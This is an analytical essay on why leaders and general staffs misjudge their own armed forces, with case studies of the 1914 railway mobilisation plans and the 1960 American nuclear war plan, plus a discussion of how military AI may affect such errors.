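# How leaders and general staffs lose understanding of their own forces, from war plans to military AI

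## How a government can be wrong about its own forces

A government that goes to war, threatens war or gives way to a threat acts partly on a self-assessment, an estimate of what its own armed forces can do. Most governments rely for this estimate on a general staff, the body of officers that plans operations and advises political leaders. The general staff relies in turn on reports from units, weapons trials and exercises. Misjudging the enemy is a more familiar mistake than misjudging one's own forces, which ought to be easier to assess because they belong to the government and must answer its questions.

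A leader may misjudge whether the equipment works, whether units can carry out the plan, or what the whole force will do once it is moving. A leader can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A missile may hit its target on every test range while the battery that fires it lacks trained crews or spare parts. Even if all the missiles and batteries perform well, the force can still put its government in a position it did not want. For example, a government that sends its bombers up as a warning has limited time to decide what to do next, because the bombers will run short of fuel.

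A government can underestimate its own forces' technology as well as overestimate it. In 1977 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for the United States Congress, criticised the plan for the GPS satellites because the system's future users had not formally established a need for it. Nearly every mobile American military platform now depends on GPS. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), which recounts the episode, finds that American planners tend to expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

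It can be hard to tell how far off an estimate was, even after the battle. If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning and loses, he may have misjudged his army or been unlucky. The usual remedy is to collect many such estimates and check his calibration, which is how closely his confidence matches how often he is right. A well-calibrated general wins about seven in ten of the battles he gave himself a 70 percent chance of winning. But real generals fight too few battles, and write down too few percentages, for anyone to measure their calibration.

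*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the probability that statements about world affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than everyone else combined. Of the statements they rated 90 percent likely, 57 percent were true, as were 32 percent of those they rated 10 percent likely. The participants answered quickly, with little at stake, and nobody asked them about their own forces, so the result supports a fairly modest claim, that the people who fill these posts start from intuitions that are much too certain. Slower, written work may give different results. Friedman cites an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who tended to be underconfident.

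### Where the errors come from

A government can be wrong about its own forces partly because reports change as they move up the chain of command. An officer's report on his unit also reflects on his own performance, and a superior who passes on bad news has to explain it. Small exaggerations can add up. If 60 percent of a battalion's vehicles run and each of four levels of command adds five percentage points, the minister reads 80 percent.

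American weapons programmes show the same pressure. The United States Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found a belief within the programme that managers had to stay positive and not dwell on problems. The article connects this belief with a "can-do" ethos in the American forces and with competition for money, which gives programme managers a reason to promise more than they know they can deliver. Optimism wins budgets more directly in procurement than in a unit's monthly readiness reports. It is reasonable to guess that those reports are distorted too, but these cases do not prove it.

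Another cause is that tests only partly resemble war. An operational test is a trial of a weapon or system by its intended users under conditions meant to resemble combat. Recreating those conditions is expensive, and the result is always incomplete because the enemy does not take part. The American Navy's rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force, fired projectiles at hypersonic speeds in trials. The Navy cancelled it in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, because barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough electricity. The trials showed that the gun could reach those speeds, but a fleet commander would also have needed to know whether a ship could power it and keep it firing in battle.

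Missile defence is a harder case because nobody could rehearse a large attack. Engineers could show that one interceptor reached one warhead, but they had to infer from that how the system would perform against hundreds of warheads arriving together with decoys. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, said that all the major engineering problems of Nike-X, a system meant to shoot down Soviet warheads, had been solved. The only site to come out of this work opened in 1975 and closed within months, because of its cost and because officials doubted that it would hold against a large attack.

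### Perrow's theory of accidents

The remaining cause is that parts of a system can interact in ways nobody foresees. The standard account is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In Perrow's terms, a system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee, and tight coupling when one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

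At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve had power, not whether it had shut, and the operators believed it was shut. They then saw the water level rise in one vessel, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling that was protecting the core. Each fault was small, and each decision made sense given the lamp and the gauge, but the combination caused the damage, and no one had written a procedure for it.

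Perrow's argument applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where he expected accidents however careful the staff were. A dam is tightly coupled, since water that goes over the top cannot be called back, but it is not complex, because anyone can see where the water will go. A university is complex, with departments that affect one another in odd ways, but it has enough slack that problems can wait. By calling accidents "normal" he meant that they follow from the system's design, not that they happen often. Safety devices help less than one would hope, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. There is no fully satisfactory way to run a complex, tightly coupled system, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise in response to its complexity, but tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control.

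Testing each part of a force does not test how the parts work together, so a general staff can have an accurate report on every component and still be wrong about the whole. Ten components form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. Armed forces on alert, with sensors, command posts and launch crews working under time pressure, seem to fit Perrow's description well.

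A weakness of his theory is that complexity and coupling have no agreed scale. When an organisation goes thirty years without disaster, the theory gives no simple way to tell whether skill or luck prevented one.

### Software fitted to data

Machine learning affects both the testing problem and the interaction problem. A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written out as rules. To make a conventional program recognise a missile launch, a programmer writes the conditions for it, such as a heat source of a certain intensity rising at a certain speed. With machine learning, engineers show the program many examples and adjust a large set of numbers until its outputs match the right answers. They can print out every one of those numbers and still not know what the program responds to. This is called opacity, which means that users, testers or makers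 cannot say why a system gave a particular output or when it will fail.

The second difficulty is distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained or tested in. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of software for early warning of nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones. If the simulation is wrong, testing the software on the same simulation will not reveal the error. Image-recognition software for finding targets is also less reliable when the scene changes.

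Armed forces put such components into weapons and into decision-support systems, software that gives a commander information or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. A newer form is the AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The person who decides is only a partial safeguard, partly because people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a habit called automation bias.

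### Why the errors matter: war as a bargain

A government that overestimates its own forces can lose a war. Its mistake can also cause a war that both sides had reason to avoid. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The political scientist James Fearon restated the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to show when it holds.

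Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The whole stake is worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the two states suffer losses of cA and cB, measured in shares of the stake. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A on average, so A will accept any settlement that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − p − cB from fighting, so it will concede any share up to p + cB. Both states therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this range is cA + cB, their combined losses from fighting. As long as war causes some loss and both sides use the same p, a peaceful bargain exists.

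Now suppose the two sides disagree about A's chances. A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, B thinks A has a 50 percent chance, and war would cost each side 5 percent of the stake. A will accept no less than 65 percent of the stake and B will concede no more than 55 percent, so no settlement is possible. If A corrects its estimate to 50 percent, it will accept anything above 45 percent, and any division that gives A between 45 and 55 percent is acceptable to both.

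| A's estimate of its own chances | B's estimate of A's chances | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 45% to 55% |
| 70% | 50% | 65% | 55% | none |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 65% to 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 55% | 35% to 55% |

The range disappears when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting, here ten points. A small error therefore doesn't prevent peace, and the more the two sides would lose, the larger the error can be. If each stood to lose 15 percent, the same disagreement would leave a range from 55 to 65. In the third row, A's true chance is 50 percent but B shares A's inflated estimate, so the two can settle, and A gets more than its forces could have won. In the last row, A underrates itself, which keeps the peace, but A may accept less than its strength would justify.

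Fearon thought that disagreement about relative strength itself needed explaining. Blainey had traced it to national moods and to leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon argued that two fully rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other does not, and each should suspect this and have a reason to share what it knows. But both gain by bluffing or hiding their strength, so neither can believe what the other tells it. His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew their reformed and largely untested army far better than the Russians did, but they could not have proved its quality without revealing how they meant to use it. Fearon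 also corrects Blainey's logic by pointing out that states can agree about relative strength and still fight, for instance because one misjudges how much the other cares about what is at stake.

Fearon's model assumes that each government has good information about its own forces and keeps it private. Under that assumption, sharing the information would reveal a settlement. When a government can be wrong about its own forces, sharing no longer guarantees one. If government A is mistaken, opening all its files to government B only passes on the mistake. B may even know better, for example because its spies have found a flaw in A's radar, but it then has a strong reason to keep quiet, since A would repair the radar.

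### Will AI deepen the errors?

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig made an early case that the American national security establishment will at times lose control of what it creates. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, he argued that technologies that are "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive" should be expected to produce accidents, unplanned effects and openings for sabotage. In his view, military superiority does not solve the problem, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. Rivals also soon acquire the same technologies, often with weaker safety standards. Danzig saw little and declining benefit in keeping a human in the loop. He held that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, and he urged the United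 States to plan for failures, design systems that recover from them, and work with its opponents to limit them.

This argument by analogy leaves out a step. AI widens the gap between what leaders believe about their forces and what is true only if leaders also trust the systems more than they should. A government that expects accidents and admits it cannot quantify the risk is uncertain about its forces but not overconfident.

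Horowitz, a political scientist who was a deputy assistant secretary in the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, describes three periods in how people trust a technology. Early on, they believe it works better than it does. Later, often after accidents, they trust it less than its improved performance warrants. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The danger of misplaced trust is greatest in the early period, but he argues that armed forces may get through it without disaster. They want weapons that work, they dislike giving up control over the most destructive ones, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems have already slowed its adoption in the American military. He leaves open whether Perrow's theory is right. In his view, people who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will see AI in nuclear systems as inherently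 risky, while those who credit planning and training will see the risk as easier to manage.

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confident a state is that its second-strike forces would survive, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed or endurance. Second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons a state could still use to retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as missiles on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate warning and launch. Horowitz contrasts Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers with the American decision to keep a crew in the B-21 bomber, and suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate than states with safer arsenals.

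This choice depends on a government's confidence in its own forces, which can be mistaken. A government that wrongly believes an enemy can track its submarines might automate part of its launch procedure to solve a problem it does not have. One that wrongly believes its submarines are safe would leave the procedure unchanged and remain vulnerable. AI may also affect these beliefs directly, since better surveillance could make hidden forces easier to find. Horowitz doubts that it will soon do so reliably, because a truck-mounted missile can move after a sensor finds it and before a strike arrives. He calls the link between confidence and risk-taking an empirical question. States have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces, and the few cases he cites could also have other explanations, such as Russia's weakness in conventional arms.

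## Railway mobilisation plans in 1914

In 1914, the armies of continental Europe could fight a major war only after their governments had called up reservists and moved them to a frontier by rail. General staffs planned this mobilisation years in advance. It was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because one misdirected train could delay many others.

In Austria-Hungary the railway bureau of the general staff wrote a war timetable that fixed which train would run on which track at which hour. Suppose a line can carry forty trains a day and the plan uses all forty. A corps that changes its destination then needs train slots assigned to other corps, which must wait or take another route. Wagons that should have returned empty to fetch the next regiment end up in the wrong province. The diverted troops also need stations that can unload guns and horses, and if those are full, the waiting trains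 block the line behind them. Richard Lein, in a chapter of *1914* (Bischof, Karlhofer and Williamson, 2014), calls the timetable a masterpiece in theory, but so inflexible that an unforeseen event could stop railway traffic altogether.

The history site Weapons and Warfare has an unsigned account of the campaign that appears to come from Norman Stone's book *The Eastern Front*. It describes a station-master in Austrian Silesia who had a breakdown, reversed all his signals and held up eight troop trains for several hours. To keep the trains evenly spaced, the railway officers made nearly all of them run at the top speed of the slowest train on the worst line, and on average they travelled more slowly than a bicycle.

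### An army in three parts

Austria-Hungary might have to fight Serbia in the south, Russia in the north-east, or both, so its chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, divided the army into three groups. One would go to Galicia, the province bordering Russia, and a small one to the Serbian border. The third, B-Staffel (B Echelon), would help to attack Serbia if Russia stayed out and go to Galicia if Russia came in. *Moltke-Conrad* (Norman Stone, 1966) gives the three groups' strengths in July 1914.

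| Group | Armies | Infantry divisions | War with Serbia alone | War with Serbia and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Staffel | First, Third, Fourth | 28½ | not called up | Galicia |
| Balkan group | Fifth, Sixth | 8 | attacks Serbia | defends the Serbian border |
| B-Staffel | Second | 12 | attacks Serbia | Galicia |

With about 20,000 men to a division, the swing group had nearly a quarter of a million men. The scheme depended on turning them round after mobilisation had begun, which Conrad believed he could do. In a report to Emperor Franz Joseph of 2 April 1914, cited in Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), Conrad wrote that it would be best to send the group north before the fifth day of mobilisation, and that he had to do it before the sixteenth.

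According to Lein, officers of the railway bureau told Conrad that he could change plans within fifteen days of the start without causing delay. Rauchensteiner adds that they also questioned whether the move was feasible, and that Conrad did not acknowledge their objections. Neither Conrad nor the bureau considered that they might have to carry out two plans at the same time.

The Austro-Hungarian army went to war in 1914 with a mobilisation plan it had never rehearsed. In May 1913 it discovered that one of its staff officers, Colonel Alfred Redl, had sold mobilisation plans to Russia. Conrad, the chief of the general staff, redrew the plans in spring 1914 and moved the assembly area in Galicia west, behind the rivers San and Dniester. The railway bureau did not have time to work all the changes into the timetable, and the war began before the staff exercises that would have tested the new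 plans, which were due that autumn.

### The order of 31 July

On 25 July, when Serbia was the only expected enemy, Conrad ordered the Balkan group and B-Staffel to mobilise. He also called up III Corps from Graz, although it was assigned to A-Staffel. Eight of the army's sixteen corps were now mobilising against Serbia. The first official day of mobilisation was 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war.

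By 30 July reports were arriving that Russia had begun to mobilise, and Conrad asked the Emperor for general mobilisation. The railway bureau first said it needed 24 hours to prepare, then said the first day of mobilisation against Russia could not be earlier than 4 August. Rauchensteiner asks what had become of the assurance about the fifth day.

On the evening of 31 July, under German pressure to concentrate on Russia, Conrad asked the head of the railway bureau, Colonel Johann Straub, whether B-Staffel could turn north at once. According to his log, Straub replied that this was technically impossible and would mean "a catastrophe". He argued that the network could not absorb the change, and that diverting only the troops who had not yet left would split units, sending one regiment of a brigade to Serbia and the other to Galicia. He also said that an immediate turn would gain nothing, because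 the troops would reach Galicia on time even if they went by way of the Balkans.

Conrad accepted this, and on 1 August army headquarters ordered the deployment to continue as begun. He had asked his question on the fourth day of mobilisation, counting from 28 July, which was within the stricter of the two limits he had given the Emperor.

Historians disagree about how much of the swing group had already left. Rauchensteiner counts 31 trains towards the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day, and estimates that they carried roughly four divisions. Stone, working from Straub's log, estimates that only 15,000 men had left. That is probably too low, since the log lists the leading troops of four divisions as already moving, along with about a third of each of two others, which would be some 13,000 men at full strength. On either estimate, most of the swing group was still at home.

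### What the delay cost

The Second Army deployed south along the rivers north of Serbia. Conrad ordered it to start for Galicia on 18 August. By then Oskar Potiorek, the commander in the Balkans, had attacked Serbia, and the fighting drew in part of the Second Army. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, two of its corps left on schedule and were the only ones in Galicia by 28 August. IV Corps began to leave on 24 August and arrived in the first week of September, and VIII Corps stayed in the Balkans. Meanwhile, the Serbs drove Potiorek back over the border.

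The same account treats the later start of general mobilisation as more damaging than the detour. To let the southward trains finish, the railway bureau had set 4 August as the first day of mobilisation against Russia, and very little moved towards Galicia before 11 August. The main forces assembled there only between 19 and 23 August. Conrad had meanwhile gone back to a plan of attack, but he could no longer change the stations where his troops would get off. Some of them marched up to a hundred miles that they could have covered by rail. The headquarters of the Third Army took five days to travel from Bratislava to Sambor, an average of about walking pace.

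Until 28 August Conrad had about 31 infantry divisions in Galicia. Russia had 35 ready against him by the 18th day of mobilisation and 45 by the 30th. His First and Fourth Armies won battles at Krasnik and Komarow in the north, but in the east the Third Army advanced into a much larger Russian force and abandoned Lemberg, now Lviv. On 11 September Conrad ordered a general retreat. In less than a month his forces on the Russian front lost about 350,000 men killed, wounded or captured, including many of the professional officers and sergeants the army needed to train replacements.

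The misdirected trains explain only part of this defeat. Lein thinks the Second Army would most likely not have changed the outcome even if it had gone straight to Galicia. Under the plan it would have stood on the left of the line, too far away to help the Third Army near Lemberg. Conrad had also guessed wrongly where the main Russian force would be. The Weapons and Warfare account is more critical of him, because by mid-August his own intelligence maps showed most of the Russian corps in the east, and he still let the Third Army march towards them.

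### The Kaiser's question of 1 August

Germany planned to send most of its army against France first and to turn on Russia after a quick victory. On 1 August a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of the general staff, to send the army east only.

In the version that the blog Chicago Boyz (2018) reproduces, Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". The arrangements had taken a year to complete, he said, and nobody could alter them once settled. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian armies to victory in 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer. The Kaiser then telegraphed King George V that for "technical reasons" he could not countermand mobilisation, but that he would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed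 French neutrality. The offer from London proved to be a misunderstanding, and the German armies went west.

Moltke had no current plan to offer in its place, because in 1913 his staff had stopped updating its scheme for a large eastern deployment. After the war, people argued over whether the railways could have managed one anyway. General Hermann von Staabs, a railway specialist of the general staff, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"), a book of tables and charts. According to Peter Tsouras, a military historian writing for HistoryNet, Staabs showed how he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days.

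Staabs was defending his profession, and he had years to work out a schedule that Moltke would have needed overnight. His tables are decent evidence that the lines and rolling stock would have been enough, but weaker evidence that the armies would have arrived fit to fight, with their supplies and staffs in the right places, which was what worried Moltke.

### Russia's partial mobilisation

Russia's ministers wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. On 24 and 25 July they settled on a partial mobilisation of four military districts, leaving out the Warsaw district, which lay between Germany and Austria-Hungary. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the general staff's mobilisation section, objected that this would wreck any later general mobilisation, because troops and trains already committed against Austria would be in the wrong places for the larger plan. If Germany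 then joined in, Russia could not defend its frontier in Poland. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II signed decrees for both partial and general mobilisation. The next day his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to order general mobilisation.

The historian Sean McMeekin reads Dobrorolsky's memoirs as proof that partial mobilisation was technically impossible, and that the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, misled the government by agreeing to it. Konstantin Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilisation as Provocation"), corrects this using a later version of the memoirs, in which Dobrorolsky wrote that the army could have mobilised the four districts without delay. The danger lay in following this with a general mobilisation, which he thought likely because Germany and Austria-Hungary were such close allies.

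Tarasov also found that English-speaking historians had used French and German translations of Dobrorolsky's memoirs. These translations rendered his impersonal Russian phrase, that the war was already foreordained, as a war already "decided", which suggests that the ministers had chosen it. Even the original calls for caution, because Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the only officer who had seen from the start that war with Germany was coming.

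### What the political leaders knew

The Emperor in Vienna knew that B-Staffel was meant to move between two fronts, and Conrad had assured him in writing that it could, but he did not test that assurance. Günther Kronenbitter writes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that neither the Emperor nor his heir, Franz Ferdinand, questioned the reasoning behind the war plans, and that civilian oversight of them seemed impossible.

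Secrecy was only part of the reason. From 1909 Conrad and Moltke discussed their plans by letter, including Germany's intention to defeat France first. Stone found that both emperors and both foreign ministries saw these letters before they were sent. He doubts that the politicians paid much attention to them, because the contents ranged from tedious technical detail to fantasy. He found no protest even where Conrad flatly contradicted his own foreign minister.

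A minister could know the strategy without knowing which options would close, or on what day. The Kaiser had access to the letters and still thought on 1 August that he could send the army east. Sazonov learned in the middle of the crisis that partial mobilisation would endanger general mobilisation. Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, may have received slanted advice. On 30 July Conrad told him it would be better to order general mobilisation on 31 July than on 1 August, although Straub had recommended 1 August that morning. Stone suggests that Conrad may have wanted to leave Berchtold less time to negotiate.

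### Timetables or commanders

A well-known interpretation holds that the leaders of 1914 were bound by railway timetables and could not avoid war once the first trains had left. Rauchensteiner comes close to this view when he writes of an "automatism" in the alliances and deployment plans, by which each step led to the next. But in Austria-Hungary's case, he and most of the other historians cited here put much of the blame on Conrad.

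The boarding dates are the strongest evidence against Straub's answer. General Béla von Lengyel, whose argument Stone calls unanswerable, pointed out that A-Staffel was not due to start boarding its trains until 7 August. The lines to Galicia were therefore free for the first days of the month, and B-Staffel, which was four days ahead in its preparations, could have used them. Rauchensteiner agrees that the army could have halted and redirected transports. It could hardly have brought regiments back to barracks days after crowds had seen them off, but redirecting them did not require it. He estimates that a direct move would have gained at least a week.

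Stone suspects that Straub refused because he and other staff officers wanted B-Staffel to destroy Serbia, and that they arranged the technical details to suit. His evidence is thin. It includes a log entry of 29 July in which Straub and two colleagues, discussing the Russian mobilisation, noted that their views were the same but did not record them. Caution would also explain the refusal. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, the railway officers claimed that they had over 11,000 transports to handle, when the true number for the Russian front was under 2,000, and ran trains of at most fifty carriages on a line that normally took a hundred.

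Conrad's motive is easier to see. He had been calling for the destruction of Serbia since 1907, he knew that the Emperor wanted Serbia beaten first, and he expected the Germans to do much of the fighting against Russia. Straub's answer let him keep the Second Army in the south for the time being. After the war Conrad blamed the railway bureau for the misdirected troops. Graydon Tunstall, in *The Habsburg Command Conspiracy* (1996), argues that Austrian writers falsified the history of these weeks. Lein, citing Tunstall, thinks the official history was written to hide Conrad's responsibility. Stone had praised the official history in 1966 for its fairness.

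Historians still give the railway timetables some of the blame. Kronenbitter ranks political considerations first among the reasons for the late turn to Galicia, but says the rigid schedules also contributed, and Rauchensteiner notes that the railway plans had only been patched since 1908. The view that a partial Russian mobilisation would have damaged a general one is well supported, but there is much less support for the idea that this made war certain. The British historian Dominic Lieven thinks diplomats could still have kept the peace for several days after the first military preparations. Technical limits also only partly explain Berlin's decisions. Annika Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* argues that German leaders consciously risked war in 1914 because they expected their chances of winning to decline.

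Lein dates Conrad's decisive mistake to 25 July, six days before Conrad put his question to Straub. Conrad could have called up only the Balkan group and kept B-Staffel, the swing group, in its garrisons until Russia's intentions were clear. By sending both, he gave up the flexibility that B-Staffel was meant to provide.

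## The American nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1991

In 1960 the United States wrote its first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). It assigned each bomber and missile to targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and set the order of the attacks. Like the Austrian railway timetable, it was hard to carry out only in part. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the German war plan of 1914. No president ever ordered the attack, so no war tested the estimates behind it. Its faults became known because a few officials examined it and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later got many of the papers declassified.

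Most of the mistakes were underestimates. Presidents did not know how much the plan would destroy, and the planners' figures left out some of their weapons' effects.

### From guidance to aim points

The war plan began with guidance from President Dwight Eisenhower. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2004) describes a November 1958 briefing on a retaliatory attack that put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower objected to "100 per cent pulverization" and wanted to know which targets the United States could destroy to paralyse the Soviet Union with the least effort. A secret working group then compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on an "optimum mix" of both. It recommended the mix, and Eisenhower approved it in February 1960. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, wrote in his diary that to "prevail", as the group defined it, the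 United States would have to kill over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

In August the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, proposed rules for putting this into effect, in a draft policy enclosed with his *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*. Planners were to achieve a 90 percent probability of severe damage to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, to important military and government headquarters, and to half the industrial floor space in major cities. They also needed at least a 75 percent assurance that the necessary weapons would reach the point of release.

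The services disagreed about who should write the plan. The Air Force wanted to give the job to its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated most of the long-range bombers and missiles. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told Eisenhower that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, would find it very hard to review a plan that another agency had written. Eisenhower sided with Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and the Air Force. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, became director of a new planning staff at his headquarters outside Omaha, Nebraska.

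Power's staff cut a list of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations. Because one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, the staff grouped the installations into 1,060 aim points, then assigned weapons to each point.

| Stage | Who prepared it | Who saw it before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on types of target | Secret working group of the National Security Council | Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs, February 1960 |
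| Damage and delivery rules | Gates and the Joint Chiefs | Eisenhower, August 1960 |
| Target list | Power's staff | Not ready when the Joint Chiefs and Gates met to approve the plan, December 1960 |
| Allocation of weapons | Power's staff | Kistiakowsky, November 1960; Gates, the Joint Chiefs and regional commanders, December 1960, all through briefings |

The December meeting confirmed Burke's warning. In his *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, he reported that those present approved the plan based on Power's presentation, "without study of SIOP by conferees". Gates and naval officers asked nearly all the questions. Burke still thought approval was justified, because Navy men had worked on the plan and every regional commander considered it better than the earlier ones.

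### How many weapons a target needs

Suppose a weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Its overall chance of success is 54 percent (0.6 × 0.9), so its chance of failure is 46 percent. If weapons fail independently, the chance that two both fail is 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46), and the chance that three all fail is just under 10 percent. A planner who needs at least a 90 percent chance of destroying the target must therefore assign three weapons to it. In general, the chance that at least one of n weapons destroys the target is 1 − 0.46ⁿ.

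| Required chance of destroying the target | Weapons needed | Chance achieved | Weapons for 1,000 such targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 78.8% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 3 | 90.3% | 3,000 |
| 95% | 4 | 95.5% | 4,000 |
| 97% | 5 | 97.9% | 5,000 |
| 99% | 6 | 99.1% | 6,000 |

Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, a similar rule in February 1961. He said that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force and raising it to 99 percent would double it. This follows from the formula. If a given number of weapons leaves a one in ten chance of failure, twice as many leave a tenth of that, or one in a hundred. The table shows a saving of only a third at 70 percent because weapons come in whole numbers. Burke made the same point when he wrote that high requirements reach the flat part of the curve, where the sixth weapon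 in the table improves the odds by about one percentage point.

The planners in Omaha went well beyond the required 75 percent chance of delivery. Each bomber or missile on alert had about a three in four chance of getting through, so a single weapon nearly met the requirement. But for 202 aim points the staff sought 97 percent, which takes three weapons at those odds. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, they later kept 97 percent for only seven aim points and set 95 percent for another 215. By this simple calculation, the lower goal still takes three weapons per aim point, because two reach only 94 percent.

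These calculations assume that weapons fail independently. But two missiles with the same faulty part may both fail, and an attack on one base may destroy every bomber there. The staff allowed for this by mixing weapon types and launch bases. Where failures were still linked, the extra weapons added less assurance than the percentages implied.

The calculation also measured only whether a target would be destroyed. If each weapon has a 75 percent chance of arriving and planners aim four at one place to be sure that one arrives, three will arrive on average. McNamara saw this in his first briefing and thought it could cause "fantastic" fallout. He asked how many weapons the rules would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with a 22-kiloton bomb in 1945. The answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each, which together had about eleven times the explosive power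 of the 1945 bomb.

By April 1961 the plan assigned 3,240 weapons to the 1,060 aim points, about three apiece. The alert force, which could launch at short notice, had 1,706 of them. According to Kaplan, the full attack had an explosive power of 7,847 megatons, and the planners estimated that it would kill 285 million people. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) gives another estimate, which includes 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

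Eisenhower had approved a mix of targets and a minimum percentage, but never set out to use 3,240 weapons. The total depended on those rules, on how Power's staff interpreted them, and on how many weapons the forces had. The planners assigned a target to every weapon system due to enter service at any time in the plan's year. The Army's chief, General George Decker, complained that the plan simply reflected the forces available. The plan could also justify expanding those forces, since Burke expected the size of the target list to largely determine future force levels.

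Some evidence supported the planners. A Pentagon agency found that the alert force would do the damage to industrial complexes that the guidance required, but not much more. However, the agency's comparison used one high-yield and one low-yield weapon for each facility, while the plan often assigned several. It also measured the plan against the required damage levels, which Burke and Decker thought were too high.

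### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky to examine the plan before its approval. Kistiakowsky spent 3 to 5 November 1960 in Omaha with two colleagues, one of them the CIA's head of scientific intelligence. Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from Eisenhower that gave him nearly the authority of the Secretary of Defense.

Power's officers stressed that their procedure was objective and relied on machine calculation. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reports that it involved so many steps of human judgment that the calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". The staff worked out two important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgment. They assigned weapons to targets by a complex procedure whose logic Kistiakowsky found "not wholly clear".

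In scoring targets, SAC gave military ones "Alfa" points and urban and industrial ones "Bravo" points. Nobody could add the two together, so the staff invented "Omega" points, which Burke called an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity". One argument for giving SAC the job had been its computers, but a Navy inquiry that October concluded that SAC used them for less than 5 percent of its targeting work.

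Kistiakowsky thought the poor method did little harm when the plan used the whole alert force, because there were so many weapons. He worried more about plans for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. The staff might assign those weapons badly, calculate too little damage, and so produce "evidence" that the United States needed more of them. He still judged the SIOP the best plan anyone could expect in the circumstances and advised Eisenhower to put it into effect.

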